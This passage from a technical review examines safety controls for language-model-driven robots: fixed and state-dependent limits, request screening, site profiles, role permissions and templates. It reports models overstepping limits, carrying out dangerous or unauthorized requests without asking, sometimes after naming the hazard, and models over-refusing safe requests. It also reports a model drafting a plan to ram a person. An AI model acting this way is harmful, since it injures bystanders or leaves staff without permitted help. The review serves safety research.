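No model could reliably tell the cases apart without the machine state, even when it had the rules. The few successes came from random variation between identical prompts. With the command alone, Mistral 7B allowed everything and Mistral Small denied everything. Because 33 of the 50 test cases were unsafe, they were correct on 34 and 66 per cent of them, respectively. An ordinary accuracy score would have made Mistral Small look much safer, although neither model was distinguishing safe cases from unsafe ones.

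Mistral 7B scored 4, and it probably used the machine state in those four pairs but not in the rest. With the state, it gave opposite answers in only four pairs, and was right each time. Random guessing would get both answers right in about a quarter of pairs, but it would also get both wrong in about a quarter, which the model never did when given the state.

A short program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right, which shows that the rules and state contained enough information. But the same rules had supplied the correct answers, so the program would have scored 15 even if a rule were wrong or missing. Its score therefore isn't independent evidence of safety. The state values were also clean, complete and current, which sensor readings often aren't, and the team didn't run any command on a machine.

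### What this implies for fixed ranges

Taukoor and colleagues don't discuss parameter gates, but the same argument seems to apply. Whether a fixed range accepts a proposed number depends only on the number. If that number is safe in one situation and harmful in another, the range must either allow the harmful use or block the safe one.

Suppose a doorway hides anyone about to step out until they are 0.3 metres beyond the delivery robot's clearance boundary. To stop from 0.9 m/s, the robot needs 0.20 metres on a dry floor, where it can brake at 2 m/s², and 0.41 metres on a wet floor that halves its braking. A range that ends at 0.9 m/s therefore allows a dangerous speed on the wet floor. Lowering the limit to 0.77 m/s makes the range safe on both floors, but rules out 0.9 m/s on the dry floor, where it is safe.

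The engineers can set every limit for the worst situation, which makes the robot slower than necessary in all the others, or they can set looser limits, which let some harmful requests through. Caps and smoothing don't remove this choice, because they depend on the previous setting and not on the floor.

Hard constraints depend on the robot's state, so the argument doesn't apply to a collision constraint in quite the same way, but it does apply to whatever the formula leaves out. A constraint that contains only geometry treats two doorways of the same shape identically, even if one is a fire exit. The condition that nobody encoded is in this sense the same problem, except that the software lacks the deciding variable altogether. Tests on a generated cost have the same gap if they were designed for one situation and the robot uses the cost in another.

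### Models that can see the situation

A language model needs the missing information to answer correctly, but current evidence suggests that models often fail to use it when they have it. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,512 household scenes with one safe and one unsafe instruction. In one scene, lighting a candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill is not, because of the curtains. Both instructions sound harmless, and the scene looks harmless before anyone acts. Thirteen vision-language models approved 88 per cent of the safe instructions but caught only 30 per cent of the unsafe ones. On average, they judged both instructions correctly in 24 per cent of scenes.

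Most of those models are about a year old, but newer ones have done badly in a similar test. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) let models from OpenAI's GPT-6 family control a simulated robot arm by writing code. Some requests were ordinary but dangerous in the scene, such as turning on an induction cooker under an empty pot. Between 71 and 100 per cent of runs with these requests ended in an unsafe state, depending on the model and its settings. No model refused or asked for confirmation, so the remaining runs were safe only because the attempt failed. GPT-6 Astra did worse with high reasoning effort (94 per cent) than with low (71 per cent), apparently because it completed more tasks.

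The arm had no optimizing controller with fixed constraints, and the prompts may not have asked the models to look for hazards. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a stronger model will notice the fire exit by itself.

### Requests from someone with no right to make them

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) points out that a robot can respect every physical constraint while carrying out a mission that nobody with authority approved. An ordinary example might be a hospital visitor who asks the delivery robot to fetch a snack while a ward is waiting for its medicine.

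The controller has no variable for who is speaking. If a nurse asks the robot to follow her to the pharmacy, and someone else asks it to follow that nurse, the model should write the same cost function for both requests. A check on the cost function can't tell the requests apart because the function doesn't include who made them, just as a text-only check can't tell whether the light curtain is clear.

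The wording of a request isn't enough to decide whether to allow it either. Taukoor and colleagues included ten commands that claimed someone had approved them. Given only the text, Mistral 7B denied none of them and Mistral Small denied all ten. A model can recognize such a claim, but checking whether it is true requires information from outside the request.

### Screening the request before planning

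*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which examines the request itself. SafeGate uses a language model (GPT-4o) to look for hazards and ordinary code to decide what to do about them.

The language model checks the request three times, first with only the command, then with a description of the scene added, and then with the system's information about the person the robot is serving added as well. Each time it checks for physical harm, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and harmful consequences. The last category covers actions that go smoothly but leave a danger behind, such as an object that someone could trip over. This category would be the natural place to catch a robot parked in a fire exit.

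The software then matches each hazard to a library of templates that people wrote in advance, and applies fixed rules:

- It rejects the request if a severe hazard can't be prevented.
- It refers the request to a person if critical information is missing, if a hazard has no template, or if it isn't clear whether a severe hazard is real or preventable.
- Otherwise, it authorizes the request.

An authorized task gets a "safety contract" with conditions that must hold throughout, conditions to check before particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot immediately. For the delivery robot, a contract might require it to always stay out of exit routes and to get consent before following someone. SafeGate checks a step-by-step plan against the contract before execution, then monitors it. With an optimizing controller, engineers could turn the conditions that must hold throughout into hard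 constraints and check the others before switching cost functions.

Obi and colleagues tested the screening stage on 230 written tasks, including 100 unsafe and 83 safe ones. Most of the others were too ambiguous to decide without more information. They compared it with two language models working alone and with two earlier systems that check requests against explicit rules:

| System | Unsafe requests accepted (of 100) | Safe requests accepted (of 83) | Ambiguous requests referred to a person |
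|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 | 28% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 43 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 10 | 72% |
| SELP | 26 | 71 | Can't refer |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 | Can't refer |

SafeGate blocked every unsafe request and six of the 83 safe ones. GPT-4o alone also blocked every unsafe request, but it blocked 40 of the safe ones. The structure around the model made it more useful, at least on these tasks.

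SafeGate's weak point is ambiguous requests. It decided nearly three-quarters of them when it should have asked for clarification. "Wait by the doors" is ambiguous in this way if the scene description doesn't identify the doors as an exit. The fixed rules also depend on the model's list of hazards. If the model lists none and reports nothing missing, the software authorizes the request.

The test tasks were synthetic, and the team also wrote the first version of the template library. Even if real requests resembled the test, no failures in 100 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. In another simulation, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, but a system that blocked everything would have scored the same. The contracts have had only a few trials on a real robot, and the team describes the results without giving numbers.

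Stopping at once is also the wrong response to some violations. If the fire alarm sounds while the delivery robot is in an exit route, the robot should leave. SafeGate's monitor halts the robot and then rejects all further actions, so the robot would block the route until someone moved it.

### Checking an action against a description of the site

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, take a more formal approach to advice about industrial plants. Engineers write a profile of the plant that contains its equipment, hazards, procedures and cases. A language model's advice becomes a structured record, and ordinary software checks the record against the profile:

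- Is the record complete and valid?
- Is the evidence available, current and consistent with the state of the plant?
- Does the record address the relevant hazard?
- Do the procedures and the model's authority allow the action?
- Does a simulation or rule predict acceptable consequences over a fixed period?

An action that fails any one question is ineligible, however well it does on the others. Each question works like a hard constraint rather than a penalty in the objective. Misra and colleagues also count waiting, verifying and passing the decision to a person as valid actions when the evidence is poor.

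The profile defines what the model may do as well as what is dangerous. At the lowest level of authority, the model may only advise. At the next, it may propose limited actions for a person to approve, and at the highest, it may propose actions within a fixed vocabulary and operating range. Its authority can shrink during an incident, but model output that describes a broader action as necessary is not grounds for expanding it. In one case about a distillation column, the correct response is to pass the problem to someone with more authority.

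For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be a profile of the hospital that lists exit routes, quiet hours, blind doorways and who may redirect a robot. That would catch the problem with the fire exit, provided someone had listed the exit. The profile's quality depends on what the engineers know, and renovations can make it out of date.

ADMITBench evaluates advice but does not act as a gate on a running machine. Its first release has two profiles, both from the same project, and includes no results for any model. The design is sensible, but nobody has yet shown that it prevents harm.

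### Limits that depend on the situation

Engineers can replace a fixed limit with a rule that uses current measurements. If the robot can brake at $b$ and has a distance $d$ in which to stop, the highest safe speed is

$$v_{\max}=\min\!\left(1.0,\;\sqrt{2bd}\right).$$

With the blind doorway's 0.3 metres, this gives 1.0 m/s on the dry floor and 0.77 m/s on the wet one. The robot no longer has to drive everywhere as if the floor were wet, but its safety depends on a floor sensor. If the sensor fails, the software should assume the lower braking power, and the robot is then no faster than under the fixed limit.

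Such a rule works only for conditions that someone thought of. To cover others, Ravichandran and colleagues use a vision-language model (Gemma 3 27B) to name areas to avoid based on the robot's camera images, such as the space around a wet-floor sign. Other software finds those areas in the image and places them on a map, and a safety filter keeps the robot out of them. In simulation, this stopped 28 of the 30 unsafe runs and let 29 of the 30 safe ones proceed. On a real four-legged robot, it stopped 13 of the 15 unsafe runs and let 13 of the 15 safe ones proceed.

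That is a large improvement on a filter that stopped nothing. But the model takes about 4 seconds to answer, and in some of the simulated failures it detected the danger too late. It can also block a legitimate trip by applying a restriction that doesn't exist. Under the tighten-only rule, such a mistake would make the hospital miss a delivery but would not cause a collision.

### Authorization by role

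The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that permissions have to exist outside natural language, as named resources, permitted operations, limits and approval requirements. For the delivery robot, a table might do:

| Person | Permitted requests | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Deliver within the ward, follow the nurse who asks | 20 minutes of following |
| Pharmacist | Deliver to any ward | Approved routes |
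| Shift supervisor | Approve new kinds of request | Until the shift ends |
| Anyone | Stop, move aside | None |

The language model turns a sentence into a named operation, and ordinary code looks it up. The 20-minute limit also ends the all-day following.

Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Action*, tested whether language models could also apply the permissions, using 202 voice commands to a car. They told each model who was speaking, whether the system had verified the speaker, what the car was doing and which functions were available. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, chose the right response 89 per cent of the time, but it approved 3 of the 161 commands that it should not have carried out immediately. Every model that performed well enough to be useful made this error at least once. A small model avoided it when given only general safety advice, but also refused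 all 41 commands that it should have carried out. Afroze and colleagues conclude that separate software must enforce the permissions.

Permission can also end while a robot is working. Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, simulated an excavator whose operator closed a dumping site after approving a job there. When the software checked permission only at the start, the excavator dumped up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil in the closed site. When it rechecked a hundred times a second, the excavator dumped nothing if the site closed before dumping began, and at most 0.33 cubic metres if it closed during dumping. The software also had to plan how to stop, because freezing the target position made the loaded arm swing back by up to 25 degrees.

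These checks require staff to have badges or logins and someone to maintain the table. They may also prevent a nurse from another ward from redirecting the robot in an emergency. Letting anyone stop the robot reduces that danger, but it also lets anyone interrupt a delivery. Permission doesn't make a request safe, since an authorized nurse can still send the robot to the fire exit by mistake.

### Approval for new kinds of objective

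A hospital could require a supervisor to approve the first request for each new kind of objective. For example, the supervisor would review the first request for the robot to follow someone, perhaps set a time limit and a rule about consent, and then allow later requests that meet those terms. This adds human judgement where the engineers' list is most likely to be incomplete.

Asking a person about every request would be unworkable. In Obi and colleagues' test, GPT-4o on its own referred 48 per cent of the safe requests to a person. At that rate, a robot that receives 40 safe requests a day would interrupt someone unnecessarily about 19 times. Staff may then stop reading the robot's questions, an effect like the alarm fatigue that Misra and colleagues say their framework only partly captures.

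Ordinary code should decide which requests count as new, since the models in Sun and Zhang's test never asked for confirmation. Delivery robots wait often, so code that checked only the cost function would treat "wait by the doors" as familiar. The code would need to treat the type of place as part of the objective, so that waiting in an unfamiliar place requires approval. The supervisor giving that approval must then know what is behind the doors, and a supervisor in an office two floors away may not.

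## What tighter limits cost in capability

Every limit that blocks harmful objectives also blocks some useful ones. The loss has two parts, expressiveness and reliability, which experiments often combine into a single success rate. Expressiveness is the set of behaviours the interface can request from the controller. Reliability is the chance that the robot correctly carries out a request within that set. If a share $q$ of people's requests falls within the set and the robot's reliability is $\rho$, the robot correctly carries out a share $q\rho$ of all requests.

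Suppose hospital staff make 100 requests. With free-form cost code, the model can express all of them, but the robot gets 81 right. With a template, the model can express 90, and the robot gets 90 per cent of those right. Both robots complete 81 requests, but the one using free-form code gets 19 wrong, while the one using the template gets 9 wrong and declines 10. The template loses that advantage if the model doesn't recognize the 10 requests it can't express and forces them into the nearest available terms.

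Reducing the model's authority doesn't always reduce its expressiveness, because many cost functions lead to the same behaviour. For example, if only the ratios between weights matter, fixing their total reduces the model's authority without ruling out any behaviour.

Even free-form code can't express every task. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives. It starts from the known result that some tasks can't be expressed with a Markov reward, which scores each step regardless of what happened earlier. "Come back by a different corridor" is one such task if the robot's state doesn't record which corridor it took on the way out.

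### An instruction that each limit rules out

All the requests below are reasonable, but each limit prevents the delivery robot from carrying one of them out:

| Limit | Request | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Template with terms for path, speed and distance to people | "Stay on the left of this bed while we push it" | No term for a position beside a moving object |
| Choice of "routine" or "urgent" | "Go at half your usual speed" | No word for it |
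| Target speed from 0.2 to 0.9 m/s | "Creep forward at 0.1 m/s" | Below the range |
| Cap of 0.18 m/s per answer, with 80 per cent blending | "Go from 0.3 to 0.9 m/s now" | The target is only 0.44 m/s after one answer |
| Fixed clearance of 0.5 m from people | "Come close enough for him to reach the tray" | The patient can't stretch that far |
| Three minutes of simulation for each new cost | "Get behind that trolley before the bed comes through" | The bed has passed by then |

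Engineers can make some of these requests possible without giving the model more authority. For example, they could let the required clearance shrink to 0.2 metres when the robot is moving very slowly. The patient could then reach the tray, and the model still couldn't edit the clearance.

### Measuring what a fixed list leaves out

A robot with a fixed list of options can fail because the list lacks the right option, because the model picks the wrong one, or because the robot carries out the right one badly. *What Does a Skill Vocabulary Cost?* (Li, Blank and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss from each cause separately. It studies learned controllers that predict about a second of arm motion at a time, so its results apply to cost functions only by analogy.

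Their software replaces each predicted motion with the nearest movement in a list of 256 recorded ones, then corrects it towards the prediction by a limited amount. Across 13 combinations of controller and benchmark, this changed the success rate by +0.6 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to +1.9. One controller succeeded 79.9 per cent of the time on its own and 79.4 per cent with the list and limited corrections, but only 58.8 per cent with the list alone. In cost templates, a few bounded numbers may similarly recover much of what a list of names leaves out.

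The team also tested a speed cap by deleting the 64 movements that exceeded it. The share of motions above the cap fell from 28.4 to 11.9 per cent, and the success rate didn't change. Halving the permitted correction lowered the share to 4.5 per cent, but reduced the success rate by 10 points. Engineers probably have to measure how each tighter limit affects the success rate.

### Robot programs with and without templates

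The largest comparison of templates with free-form code is in *Toward Agentic Robotics*, by Lai and colleagues at Google and seven universities. They had three models write programs for simulated robots: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, from weakest to strongest. Each model wrote either free-form Python or a program that followed one of five templates:

- A coroutine produces one action at a time.
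- A rule list carries out the first rule whose condition holds.
- A behaviour tree arranges predefined steps and checks in a tree.
- PDDL, a planning language, describes a goal and the available operations, and a search program finds the sequence.
- ReKep describes each stage of a task through constraints on selected points, such as a cup's handle.

The models wrote their programs before the tests and could not revise them. All programs for a task faced the same test episodes, at least 20 per task. The team tried all five templates on three groups of tabletop tasks, but only behaviour trees and PDDL on the other four groups. This gives 23 main comparisons per model. Averaging them within each group gives these changes in success rate, in percentage points, when a template replaces free-form Python:

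| Tasks | Flash | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tabletop tasks | +20.0 | −15.6 | +0.1 |
| Tabletop, objects in new positions | +5.3 | −13.6 | +4.0 |
| Tabletop, task changed | +2.1 | −0.6 | −18.0 |
| Tasks that need memory | +7.3 | +7.4 | −1.8 |
| Two-armed tasks | +8.7 | −6.0 | −0.5 |
| Kitchen tasks | +9.8 | −1.0 | +3.2 |
| Contact tasks, such as inserting a plug | −6.9 | +6.2 | −0.9 |
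| **Mean of the 23 comparisons** | **+7.6** | **−5.9** | **−3.0** |
| **Significant gains / losses** | **13 / 0** | **3 / 11** | **1 / 5** |

Templates clearly helped the weakest model and, on average, hurt the other two. But the average loss for Opus came from a single group, in which the task changed. Its free-form programs succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time in that group, and templates lowered this by 9.4 to 21.9 points. Without that group, templates raised Opus's success rate by an average of 1.1 points.

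One likely reason is that Opus's programs could call a learned controller in most groups. On standard tabletop tasks, the programs left 95 per cent of the work to that controller, so their form hardly mattered. The controller did poorly when the task changed, so the programs had to do more themselves.

The results also varied widely between tasks. The median change across individual programs was zero, so the averages come from large gains and losses on some tasks. In a separate test on memory tasks, Lai and colleagues compared free-form Python with an explicit state machine, which lists the stages of a task and the conditions for moving between them. Success rates differed by at most 3.6 points, and no difference was significant. They conclude that strong models write this kind of structure without a template.

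None of these programs was a cost function for an optimizing controller. ReKep comes closest, because its original version passes its constraints to an optimizer. ReKep produced both the largest gain for Flash, 33.8 points on standard tabletop tasks, and the largest loss for Opus, 21.9 points when the task changed. Applying the average for all templates to any one design is therefore risky.

The study also measured task success, not harm. A program that knocked over a glass while finishing its task could still count as a success unless the benchmark checked the glass. The results are good evidence that a template can make a strong model somewhat less capable, but they can't show whether it provides enough safety to justify that loss.

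### The closest test with cost functions

No published experiment seems to compare a cost template with fully free-form cost code on the same controller and also measure harm. The closest is the test in *Objectives as Policies*, where Lu and colleagues removed their library of twelve cost terms but kept the same model and MPC settings. The paper gives little detail about what the model wrote without the library, so the code may not have been fully free-form.

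With self-review, the success counts were:

| Task (10 trials each) | Without the library | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| Put an eraser on a box | 5 | 9 |
| Tilt a cup | 3 | 4 |
| Push a box directly | 3 | 7 |
| Push a box with an eraser | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | **14 of 40** | **26 of 40** |

If the trials are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the overall improvement runs from about 9 to 51 points. The library therefore probably helped, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

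The library could also express all four tasks, so the test measured reliability but not the range of tasks the library can express. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the library determines which objectives the model can express. For example, none of its terms sets a contact force, so the model can't make the arm press on something with five newtons. The library would do worse on a test that included such tasks.

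A fixed list helps when it contains what the task needs, but hurts when the task changes in a way the list's designers didn't expect. This may explain why the results seem to conflict with those for Opus in the harness study.

### Rewards that failed until the model could scale them

In Field, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Touch*, a language model designs rewards for a robot hand that must turn an object in its fingers without dropping it. In the earlier method that the team built on, the model writes a reward $R$ and the software adds a fixed bonus $B$ for success:

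$$R_{\text{total}}=R+B.$$

The model controls the scale of $R$ but not $B$. If the other terms in $R$ add up to about 1,000, a bonus of 10 hardly affects what the hand learns. If they add up to 0.1, the bonus outweighs everything else. Field and colleagues therefore included the success bonus and the penalty for dropping the object as variables in the prompt, so the model could scale them within its formula. They did not tell the model what conditions triggered either one.

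They tested five models with and without this change. They also tried a revised prompt that listed the names and types of more than 70 available variables. The table gives the best result for each model, in full rotations per episode:

| Model | Neither change | Revised prompt only | Scalable bonus and penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 5.46 |
| o3-mini | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 5.38 |
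| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 5.48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.18 | 0.02 | 5.42 | 5.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 5.26 | 5.08 |

None of the five models produced a working reward until it could scale the bonus and penalty, so a small restriction, fixing their scale, was enough to make every model fail. Three of the models also needed the revised prompt. With both changes, every model beat 4.92 rotations, the best result from a reward designed by experts. The experiment can't show whether the bonus or the penalty mattered more, because the team always made both scalable together.

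But all of this took place offline, in simulation. The model wrote 20 rewards per experiment, and the software trained a controller on each. The team then chose the best reward, trained new controllers with it, and transferred the result to a real hand. A bad reward wasted computing time, but no controller trained on it ever ran on the hand. Letting the model scale down a collision penalty would be much more dangerous on a robot that adopts a new cost function while it works.

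The delivery robot's engineers could probably solve the scaling problem without giving that permission, by fixing the total of the weights the model sets, as *Hey Robot!* does, and scaling each term to a similar size. Field and colleagues did not test this.

### Designs between a template and free-form code

A cost function can combine fixed parts with parts the language model generates. *LARG, Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation* (2023) describes an early example. Its fixed parts are terms that many tasks share, such as a bonus for lifting an object or a penalty for taking too many actions, and the model writes only the part specific to the task. The main reason for this split was that models at the time made fewer mistakes when they had less code to write.

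Engineers can also use a template by default and allow reviewed code when someone needs something new. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (Khalastchi, 2026) describes how a robot consortium moved in this direction. From 2022, the consortium built shared software for several robots, including an office robot called Alice. Developers wrote "handlers", each of which defined a permitted behaviour, and a language model matched what people said to one of them. For example, it turned "Do you know Bob's whereabouts?" into a request to locate a person named Bob. The robot could decline a request that matched no handler.

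A demonstration without a robot showed why the developers had reason to be careful. Asked for a plan to "ram Bob", ChatGPT produced a plausible sequence for approaching and driving into him. The approved handlers blocked actions like this, but Khalastchi calls them "brittle and laborious to extend". In later experiments, a model could propose code for a new handler, but the robot could use it only after a developer approved it. Khalastchi recommends separating permission to propose an action from permission to carry it out.

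The account is one engineer's recollection, and it doesn't report how many useful requests the robots declined or how many bad proposals the developers caught. The robots also chose among whole behaviours instead of cost functions. Still, a cost template could share a weakness of the robots' software. The software stored earlier matches to save time, so it could repeat a wrong match indefinitely, even though every handler had been approved.

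A nurse might ask the delivery robot to stay on the left of a moving bed. The robot declines, and the software records the request. A model then writes a new cost term offline, and an engineer reviews its sign, units and behaviour when the bed's position is missing. Once the term passes its tests, it goes into the library. This is too late to help the first nurse that day, but the robot can use the term to help later ones. The engineer also reviews only one short term, instead of a new cost function for every request.

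#### A library that grows

Approving one more term can roughly double the number of possible cost functions. If the model can switch each of twelve terms on or off, it can make 4,095 combinations with at least one term. A thirteenth term raises this to 8,191, not counting the different weights the model could choose. Engineers can't review them all, but they can test the new term with each of the other twelve and limit its weight.

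The harness study has some evidence that shared libraries work well. In one experiment, Lai and colleagues kept the models' first programs unchanged and let the models improve a shared set of helper functions through practice. After four rounds, the success rate was about the same as after eight rounds of rewriting the programs themselves.

In a test of whether revisions need a check, the first programs succeeded 30.9 per cent of the time on one set of two-armed tasks. Success rose to 34.9 per cent when the software kept a revision only if it solved more practice episodes than the old version and failed at most two that the old version had solved. When the software kept every revision, success fell to 29.1 per cent.

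A stricter check, which rejected any revision that broke even one solved episode, lowered the final success rate from 75.4 to 72.0 per cent on contact tasks and from 81.7 to 72.1 per cent on another set of two-armed tasks. A hospital might accept the looser rule for tests of speed or smoothness, but it should not accept it for tests of clearance, where a single new failure could injure someone.

A library can also improve without growing. In Li and colleagues' study of recorded movements, a library built from one set of tasks lost 4 to 8 points on a different set. Rebuilding it at the same size from both sets recovered nearly all the loss, and did better than adding new movements to the old library. Removing five heavily used movements made no clear difference, because similar ones could replace them. If cost terms behave the same way, engineers could often remove a troublesome one without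 losing much capability.

#### Wider ranges after testing

Under staged authority, the model starts with narrow ranges, and engineers widen them as evidence accumulates. For example, the delivery robot's highest target speed could start at 0.6 m/s, then rise to 0.75 and finally to 0.9 m/s. To support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, engineers would need 300 trips without a failure at each stage, or about eight days at 40 trips a day.

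The trips must include the speeds engineers want to approve next. Thousands of safe trips at 0.6 m/s provide little evidence about 0.9 m/s, where the robot needs more than twice the distance to stop. Engineers should test the next range in simulation and in a controlled area before letting the model use it. They should narrow the range again after an accident, or if the safety filter starts to intervene more often.

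A new language model may need new tests. If engineers have tested every setting in the range, the results still hold for any model. But if the evidence comes from ordinary trips, it covers only the settings that the old model used, and a new model could use settings that nobody has tried.

### Whether better models make templates unnecessary

The harness study supports removing templates as models improve, since templates helped the weakest model but not the strongest. A template that exists only to prevent mistakes that newer models rarely make will eventually do more harm than good.

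A model can write a cost function well and still choose a harmful objective. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on robot tasks that could be completed safely or dangerously. In one, the robot has to put down a knife near a child, either on the table or in a drawer. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 per cent of tasks, but more than 28 per cent of its plans were dangerous.

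Among 18 open models of different sizes, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 per cent. The share of plans that avoided danger, whether or not they would have worked, only ranged from 38 to 57 per cent. The researchers found that the share of tasks a model completes safely, $S$, is close to

$$S\approx F\times A,$$

where $F$ is the share of workable plans and $A$ is the share that avoid danger. The share that reach the goal dangerously is then about $F(1-A)$. If $A$ stays at 50 per cent while $F$ rises from 40 to 100 per cent, safe completions rise from 20 to 50 per cent of tasks, and so do dangerous ones.

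Three commercial reasoning models did better, with $A$ from 71 to 81 per cent, so awareness of danger can improve. But newer tests still find large gaps. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models ordinary requests in scenes with a hidden hazard. The rate of hazardous actions rose from 14 per cent when the models answered questions in a chat to 47 per cent when they controlled a simulated arm, mostly because of the open-weight models. In 73 per cent of the unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before it acted.

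*Inspect Robots* (2026) describes a similar problem with current commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. For several of the four unsafe instructions in the test, no model refused more than 5 per cent of the time. Software kept every command within the robot arms' operating limits, which protected the equipment but didn't make the instructions safe. Models that excel at writing code may not be any safer. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that they often do badly on a test of physical safety for drones.

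These results weaken the case for giving a better model more authority, but they don't show that a template is the right protection. A model can send the robot to the fire exit through a template with a position term as easily as through free-form code. A fixed constraint around the exit would prevent both, and engineers who have such constraints can safely loosen the template as models improve. In a system without them, like the one Cicek and colleagues built, engineers who add a template would need to put another protection in place before removing it, however good the model has become.
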